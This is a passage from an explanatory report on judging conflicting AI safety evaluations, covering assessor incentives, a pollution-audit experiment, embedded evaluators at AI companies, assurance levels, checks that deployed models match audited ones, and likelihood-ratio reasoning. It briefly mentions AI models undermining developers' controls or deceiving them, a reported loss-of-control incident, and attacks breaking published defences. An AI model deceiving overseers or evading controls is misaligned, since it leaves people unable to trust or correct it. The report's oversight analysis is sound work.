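Unpublished studies with unfavourable results may not explain the gap in every field. A criminological analysis of evaluators' influence, covering 42 studies, found no statistical sign that such studies were missing, although these checks can easily fail to detect a few missing studies in so small a collection.

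### What each explanation would mean for an AI safety measure

Better implementation is usually a weaker explanation for AI than for teaching, because every user of the same version of an app gets the same software. The explanation becomes plausible when the measure depends on staff, such as human reviewers, or on other companies. A developer that sells a safety filter may set it up carefully for its own test, while a busy customer may install it with the wrong settings.

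Suppose such a developer reports that its filter stops 90% of harmful requests, and outside assessors who test a customer's website report 62%. These two figures alone can't show whether the assessors or the installations caused the gap. If each side also grades the other's test, the result might be:

| | Developer's installation | Customer's installation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's graders | 90% | 70% |
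| Outside graders | 82% | 62% |

In this invented case, the installation accounts for 20 points of the 28-point gap and the graders for 8. Most of the developer's claim holds for the product it runs itself, and the developer could help its customers most by making the filter harder to install badly. But people who use the customer's website still get the weaker protection, so the developer should not advertise 90% to them. If the graders had caused nearly all of the gap, the 90% figure would be too high even for the developer's own product, and better installation would change little.

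A developer can also choose its sites, as Eisner's critics suggested. If it publishes results only from its three most careful customers, outsiders could repeat those tests and confirm every number, even though the average customer would get worse results.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Comparing existing studies can't show what would happen if the same assessors had different incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

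Plants there with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

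The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half at random for a new arrangement, which had four elements:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
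4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors of these plants did not expect the back-checks, and the readings did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both arrangements.

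| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reports continued, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

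The auditors may not have falsified every mismatched reading. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment for the visit, whereas the back-checks came without warning. But plants under the new arrangement also knew when their auditor was coming, and their gap was only 5 points. Preparation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 29-point gap.

The change also did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement within firms was less certain (p = 0.12) when measured by the gap between each firm's readings and the back-checks.

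Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its most severe penalties for them. It threatened to close or cut off power to more than 70% of plants with readings over ten times a limit, but fewer than 10% of those with readings above a limit but less than one and a half times it. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimated effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that those high readings were genuine.

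Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because auditors' readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began in the second year. But it began for every auditor in the scheme at once, so another change at that time could have caused the rise. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on reporting as before. They also expect that a fixed fee from a central fund would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

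OpenAI says it does not tie payment for contracted assessments to results, which addresses one incentive, but it still chooses the assessors. The Gujarat results are good evidence that people doing the same work report differently when the organisation they assess no longer hires and pays them. They are weaker evidence about how biased AI assessors are, because pollution auditors competed on price and sold a fairly standard service, while AI assessors are fewer and may depend more on their reputations. Duflo and colleagues think reputation can give auditors better incentives in markets with few firms, but add that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

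### How little direct evidence there is for AI

No published study seems to have compared developers' and outsiders' findings on a large set of AI safety measures, using the same versions and the same definition of failure. The study in which attackers broke most of 12 published defences comes closest. But the attackers adapted their methods to each defence, so the gap between their results and the original papers' reflects a tougher test as well as any effect of the authors' interests.

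In individual disputes, findings do not always favour the interests of those who report them. X claimed a smaller improvement in Grok than AI Forensics measured, and a team with ties to a competing chatbot company found far fewer harmful answers from GPT-5 than CCDH did with the same prompts.

It would be a mistake to use the ratio of 1.7 from education as a standard discount. Dividing OpenAI's 65% reduction in undesired ChatGPT responses by 1.7 gives 38%, almost exactly what its clinicians found. The match is a coincidence, because 1.7 is an average for gains in test scores, and the 65% and the clinicians' figure compare the updated model with different earlier models.

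Researchers could get better evidence by collecting pairs of results, one from a developer and one from outsiders, for the same model version and type of harm. If the outsiders found the higher failure rate in 15 of 20 pairs, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. The researchers would have to choose the pairs before seeing the results. Outsiders may not publish a test in which a product did well, so pairs drawn only from published reports would exaggerate the gap.

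### What outsiders stand to gain

A campaign group needs attention to influence governments and raise money, and a report that a chatbot endangers children attracts more attention than a report that the chatbot has improved. This can affect which products and subjects the group tests, which answers it quotes and how it words the press release. A small charity with less money than the company can still have a stake in the result, because its next grant may depend on a single report.

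Rival firms gain from comparisons that make a competitor look worse, and they can produce them without falsifying anything by choosing a subject on which their own product does well. A company that makes a mental-health chatbot will naturally test mental health, and might find that its product beats general assistants there even if it is worse at everything else. The comparison can still be correct, but readers should ask who chose the subject and whether the company tuned its product on similar prompts.

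Contracted evaluators have reasons to please the developer they assess. An evaluator that embarrasses the developer may not get early access to the next model, and without it, the evaluator can't publish anything on launch day. So it might leave out a doubtful finding or accept softer wording without being asked. But an evaluator also damages its reputation if it misses a weakness that users find a week later.

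Academics and security researchers can have the opposite incentive, because a paper about breaking a well-known safeguard is usually more interesting than one reporting 300 failed attempts.

Selective publication can distort results in either direction. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts, and someone tests it ten times with 50 fresh prompts each time. By chance alone, the lowest failure rate among the ten tests will average about 12%, and the highest about 29%. A company that publishes only the lowest and a campaign group that publishes only the highest will seem to disagree badly, even though each has reported a real test accurately.

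### Whether published methods make motives irrelevant

An assessor accused of having an interest can reply that its methods and data are public, so anyone can check the result. This is a good reply to someone who only points to a motive. If a campaign group publishes its prompts and the full answers, a critic can grade the answers again. If the chatbot explained how to hide an eating disorder, that answer is harmful even if the group needs donations.

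The reply works well against exaggerated conclusions. In medicine, Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others. A careful reader can notice such a mismatch in a single paper.

Other kinds of bias are harder to find. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, starting with how it frames the question. A drug company might compare its product with a weak alternative and still run the trial perfectly. An AI company might also compare its new filter with an unusually bad old model, and publishing every answer would not correct for the unfair comparison.

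Standard checks of trial methods cover questions such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether those involved knew who was receiving the drug (blinding). *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* (McAvoy, 2017) reports that sponsored studies did no worse than others on most of these checks and did better on blinding. A reader who looked only for technical flaws might therefore trust the sponsored studies more. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the bias they found.

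A report may also leave out information that readers need to judge it. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that some education studies did not disclose the developer's funding and that she often had to ask the researchers. Readers also can't tell from one audit report whether the auditor took the readings. In Gujarat, the excess of values just below the limit across hundreds of reports was a warning sign, but a second measurement was needed to show that the auditors had misreported.

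An assessor's interests are therefore a reason to look for missing tests and convenient comparisons, but they do not show how far to adjust the result. A dated plan and the full results would let readers check for selection. In the chatbot example, someone who saw all ten results could average them and get close to the true 20%, whether the company or the campaign group had run the tests.

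## Choosing assessors and arranging their access

An assessor who depends on the deployer for work, data and permission to publish can produce a misleading report without misstating anything. Much of that risk comes from the terms of the assessment, which the two sides usually agree before testing starts. Readers can judge a result better if they know who chose the assessor, who paid, what the assessor could see, who set the questions, who could delay or edit the report, and how long the finding was meant to remain valid.

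### The terms of an assessment

When the deployer selects the assessor, work can begin quickly, and the company can pick people who already know its systems. But it can also avoid anyone with a reputation for strictness, and assessors know this. A regulator could assign assessors at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but that only works if there are enough qualified people. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests milder safeguards, such as standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit.

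Some deployers also approve individual assessors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends to work in OpenAI's offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic. An assessor can guard against this by publishing how many people the company turned down.

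If the deployer pays the assessor, charities don't have to pay to check a rich company, but the assessor may hope for another contract. The concern is greater when the two have other business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to assess it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has objected to such ties in an open letter.

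Other assessors refuse payment. METR took none from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing fees makes an assessor depend on donors, who may not want to fund routine checks year after year. A levy on all large developers would avoid both problems, but a public body would have to collect it and decide how much each assessment should cost.

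Someone who tests only the public product needs no permission and can publish anything, but sees only the finished version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers and hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is still sound for harms that happen before release.

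METR's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

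The deployer usually knows best where its risks lie, so it can help set useful questions, but it can also choose questions it expects to answer well. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo examines four agreed claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls and that models have not tried to undermine those controls during internal use. These claims are important and an assessor could refute them, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. If the evidence pointed to a problem elsewhere, Apollo would have to ask for more access. An agreement can allow for this by reserving part of the assessor's time for questions the assessor chooses after seeing the first results.

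Companies have good reasons to read a report before publication, because it may contain errors, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A right to approve publication goes much further, because it lets the company block an unfavourable report. A right to redact is safer, but it can remove the evidence and leave only the conclusion. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

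Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but readers should then treat METR's conclusion as well-informed expert opinion, because they can't verify it. Delay can do as much damage as redaction, because the product may change before the report comes out. A fixed deadline for the company's review limits the delay.

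A finding also needs a rule for when it expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding name the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the product, and lapse when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after major releases or incidents, and monitor the product's behaviour continuously. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. If every adjustment to a filter invalidated the finding, a company that adjusted its filter weekly would need a new finding every week, and it might put off useful fixes to keep the current one valid.

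### What embedded evaluators have received

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ considerably:

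| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Training data, test results and model versions relevant to four claims | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI decides on any further access |
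| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic offers the more generous terms, but only to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions.

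OpenAI has not yet provided the access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he spoke of "employee-like access" and that Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, where staff might mention problems that never reach a formal report. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The company and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

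Two of OpenAI's conditions could hide important findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it would also exclude a true account with no documents behind it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results on internal models, although models can do harm before release. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this will help only if the committee acts on them.

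OpenAI's other two assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, which seems right. Under the definitions used here, all of these arrangements are contracted assessments, even if no money changes hands, because the company sets the terms of the assessor's access.

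Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

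### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, with some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
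| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing with safeguards removable, staff interviews and samples of logs | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or hardware |
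| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, with surprise inspections | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with about fifteen staff interviews and extensive internal data, look closest to AAL-2. Transluce's six weeks fall between the lowest two levels. An AAL-1 audit can't settle an accusation that a company hid bad results, because the auditor would be relying on the company for the list of tests.

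According to the paper, AAL-3 appears at least very difficult today and AAL-4 appears infeasible. To rule out secret training, an auditor has to account for what all of a company's processors were doing, which is technically hard. The auditor also needs full access to models without creating a new way to steal them. Organisations are not ready either, since AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on multi-year engagements, payment from a source other than the company, and a body to inspect the auditors' work. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips themselves. The paper's guess in January 2026 was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Both dates now look optimistic, because the first embedded pilots started only in the autumn and with much narrower access.

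### Confirming that the public gets the system that was tested

Even a thorough audit provides little information about a product if the company runs a different version for the public. This can happen unintentionally, since engineers may update a filter after the audit or send some users to a cheaper model when demand is high.

An auditor with internal access can start with the deployment logs. The company calculates a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for the model the auditor tested and for each model it puts into service. If two hashes match, the files are the same. Ordinary software can do this now, but the auditor has to trust that the log is complete. A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to its entries, but not entries that were never made. The filters and hidden instructions around the model need their own hashes, because the same model can behave quite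 differently without them.

Outsiders without access to the logs can repeatedly send the same prompts to the audited version and the public product, and compare how often each answer occurs. If the audited version recommends seeing a doctor in 70% of its answers to a question and the public product does so in 60%, a tester would need about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Combining results from many varied prompts makes the two versions easier to tell apart. But a difference shows only that something changed, and even if the answers match, the versions may still differ on subjects that nobody tested.

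Testers also have to sample many accounts. If 5% of users get a weaker version that fails half the time, while everyone else gets one that fails 10% of the time, the average failure rate is 12%, which a tester could easily mistake for the normal rate. Testing 60 randomly chosen accounts gives a 95% chance of including at least one with the weaker version, and comparing failure rates between accounts could then reveal it. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes these statistical signatures in AAL-2, so it treats them as usable soon, but auditors still have to agree on how large a difference should count.

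Hardware attestation would give stronger evidence. A chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature and compares the software with the audited version. The chip can also run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed area where the company can't see the auditor's prompts and the auditor can't copy the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in public use. Attestation covers only the chips that take part. To show that every user gets the audited system, a company would have to prove that no requests go to other machines, and nobody can yet do this across a large AI service.

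### Other ways in for outsiders

Most outside testing is less ambitious than embedded work. Companies usually report contracted tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. These tests can influence a release, and readers get the results on launch day. But the company writes the card, so readers often see only a summary of the assessor's work.

Government institutes also test advanced models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits American and British institutes with concrete improvements to its systems. That is good evidence that testing helped, although the company is again describing improvements to its own systems.

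At the other extreme, some assessors have hardly any access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on AI, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They worked mainly from public material and a survey that four of the companies didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade. Such grading is a reasonable way to compare published commitments and notice when companies weaken them, but it can't show whether a particular filter works.

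Anyone who finds a flaw can report it, but they need to find the right form. Of the twelve reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight share reports with other organisations. Their forms have between seven and 53 questions. People submit more reports when the form is short, but engineers need the detail a longer form collects to fix the problem. FLARE-AI, the alternative Longpre and colleagues propose, requires only six answers, has further questions where they are relevant, and can send one report to several developers at once, which would save work when the same trick works on several companies' models. But the number of reports depends on who happens to look for flaws, so it measures harm no better than a count of bans does.

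Testers also need legal protection. Someone who deliberately gets a chatbot to break its rules may breach the company's terms, and could lose an account or face a lawsuit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith testers who follow accepted practices. Without those conditions, an attacker who was caught could claim to be a researcher. A company's promise not to sue is not enough where the test itself may be a crime, as with tests involving sexual images of children. Of the twelve reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on such material.

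### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so most harms in consumer disputes fall outside it.

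The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. Providers of the riskiest models have to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few evaluators.

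Other proposals concern the auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let state-approved private bodies certify models, and developers sued over an injury could use a certificate in their defence. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

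In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as partly fulfilling that commitment. The companies still control most of the terms, so two of them could meet the commitment with very different degrees of openness.

Governments can also act after an incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation and depends on what the state counted as an incident. But a court case could make public internal records that no voluntary assessor has been allowed to publish.

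Most of these rules require procedures, such as publishing a plan, following it or hiring an auditor. A company can do all of this even though its safety measure doesn't work, or break a rule while the measure works well. Two disputes over compliance illustrate this.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both positions. The watchdog read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in any model with a High cyber rating, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needs these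 safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model lacked this ability.

Part of this dispute is about wording. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, but an explanation given on release day can't establish what the earlier text required. The watchdog pointed out that OpenAI could have avoided the problem by revising the framework first. OpenAI's reading may still be correct, but a company that writes, interprets and applies its own rule should expect little benefit of the doubt.

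The remaining question, whether the model has long-range autonomy, is factual. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though a high ranking doesn't prove that a model has the kind of autonomy described in the framework. An outside team could have tested the model on longer tasks and compared the results with a threshold set in advance.

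California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so no official finding could settle the matter at the time. Even a finding against OpenAI would establish only that the company broke a promise it was legally bound to keep, not that the missing safeguards would have prevented any harm or that the model caused any.

Such disputes are likely to recur because many frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found a median of 18% and a high of 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. SB 53 may encourage vague commitments, since a company can be fined for breaking a precise one but can hardly be fined for breaking a vague one.

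### Two counts of New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers to have an independent bias audit from the past year before they use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

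Both sides looked at the same companies, so the choice of sample can't explain the gap. Part of it may exist because the Comptroller's 17 cases were only potential violations. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or may not use a tool that the law covers, and an outsider often can't tell which. Confirming the cases would require asking each employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives the results. But even if only a third of the 17 were confirmed, there would be about six violations, compared with the department's one. The Comptroller therefore has good evidence that the city's checks missed likely violations, but not an exact count of them.

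Neither count measures discrimination. The bias audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no minimum result. Suppose one employer's tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and the employer publishes the audit on time. Another employer's tool selects 40% of men and 39% of women, but the employer forgets to publish the audit. Only the second employer has broken this law, although the first may have broken other laws against discrimination. Every employer could therefore comply with this law while bias remained widespread.

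### Objections to outside audits

Cost is the most common objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. A company that trains the most advanced models can afford this, but a small firm that adds a filter to someone else's chatbot cannot. Retesting the filter costs far less and may answer the question better. Deep audits are worth the cost mainly when the harm could be very large or the important evidence exists only inside the company.

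Companies also worry about secrecy, with good reason, because one evaluator may work for several competitors. METR, for example, now has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators can work on company computers, separate the teams that handle different clients, and show unredacted findings to a regulator or board instead of the public. These arrangements protect secrets fairly well, but the public still has to trust whoever sees the full findings, without having chosen them. It helps if the report states which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

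The shortage of experts is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right if the aim is to review everything, but six people can still answer a narrow question well, such as whether a monitor catches the incidents it should, provided the company doesn't advertise the result as approval of all its work. Accreditation would help more people enter the field, though strict requirements could protect the few organisations already in it from competition.

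Finally, audits can turn into box-ticking. An auditor who confirms that a company has a policy, a committee and a training course may never find out whether its safety filter stops anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this danger and calls on auditors to protect their criteria from gaming. A contract can go further by requiring every audit of a safety measure to include at least one test of its effect, with the threshold for success agreed beforehand.

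## Reaching a verdict from conflicting evidence

Two sound reports can still conflict after everyone has checked the versions, definitions and graders. Each report should then count according to how much more likely its findings would be if the measure worked than if it failed. The author's reputation is a poor guide to this, because a respected laboratory may run a test that its filter would pass even if it didn't work, while a small charity may run one that only a working filter would be likely to pass.

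### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the measure worked) / P(report, if it failed)

A ratio above 1 supports the measure, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the report is uninformative. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building safety arguments, traces the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking. The European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI, 2024) bases the evaluation of findings on this ratio in every forensic discipline, so courts also see it in forensic reports.

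To combine reports, the reader starts with the odds that the measure worked and multiplies them by each ratio in turn. Odds of 1 mean that success and failure are equally likely. In this invented example, the deployer reports success and an outside test then reports failure:

| Evidence | Probability if the measure worked | Probability if it failed | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability that it worked |
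|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Favourable self-evaluation | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 58% |
| Adverse outside test | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 21% |

The final probability is 0.27 / (1 + 0.27), or about 21%. The self-evaluation barely changes the odds because a deployer that uses its own detector and familiar prompts would probably have reported success whether or not the measure worked. The deployer's interests affect the calculation only through the 0.70, not as a standard discount on the result.

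Now suppose the outside assessors tested an old version with only part of the measure. An adverse result would then be quite likely even if the complete measure works, so we raise its probability to 0.60 if the measure works and 0.75 if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.80. The odds that the measure works become 1.36 × 0.80 = 1.09, a probability of about 52%, which changes the conclusion from "probably failed" to "could be either".

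A report against its author's interest can be much stronger evidence than one that serves it. If each side publishes whatever it finds, the figures in the table also give the ratios for the opposite results. An admission of failure by the deployer would have a ratio of 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17, making it stronger evidence than the deployer's report of success. A clean result from the outsiders would have a ratio of 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4.

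Two readers who accept the same ratios can still disagree if they started with different levels of confidence. A reader who was 80% confident in the measure at the start would end at 52%, while the even-handed reader would end at 21%. The probabilities are also judgements, so it helps to vary them. If the deployer would report success only half the time for a failed measure, 21% becomes 28%. If the outsiders would report failure 30% of the time for a working one, 21% becomes 35%. *Assurance 2.0* generally favours labels such as low, medium and high over numbers. That is sensible for a published verdict, but working through the numbers once shows which disagreement is worth investigating.

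### When reports share their errors

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports err independently. Whether the measure worked or failed, a mistake in one report must not make a mistake in the other more likely. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes the assumption as reasonable only when the tests rest on different biology, for example when one examines tissue and the other detects the germ's DNA. For AI, two assessments would need different prompts and graders, and preferably different kinds of access.

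Sharing prompts or graders makes reports agree more often than they should. This dependence matters little in the worked example because the reports disagree. Even the strongest positive dependence that the example's figures allow would only lower the 21% figure to 18%. Dependence matters far more when a reader treats several matching reports as confirmation.

Suppose a second outside team also reports failure, again with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.75. The chance that both tests come out adverse is

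P(both adverse) = a² + c

where a is the chance for one test, and c, the covariance, is the extra agreement from shared errors. It has one value if the measure worked and another if it failed. For a moderate degree of dependence, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets each covariance halfway between zero and its maximum.

| How the two outside tests are related | Combined ratio | Probability that the measure worked |
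|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.04 | 5% |
| Moderately dependent | 0.13 | 15% |
| Same prompts and grader, always the same result | 0.20 | 21% |

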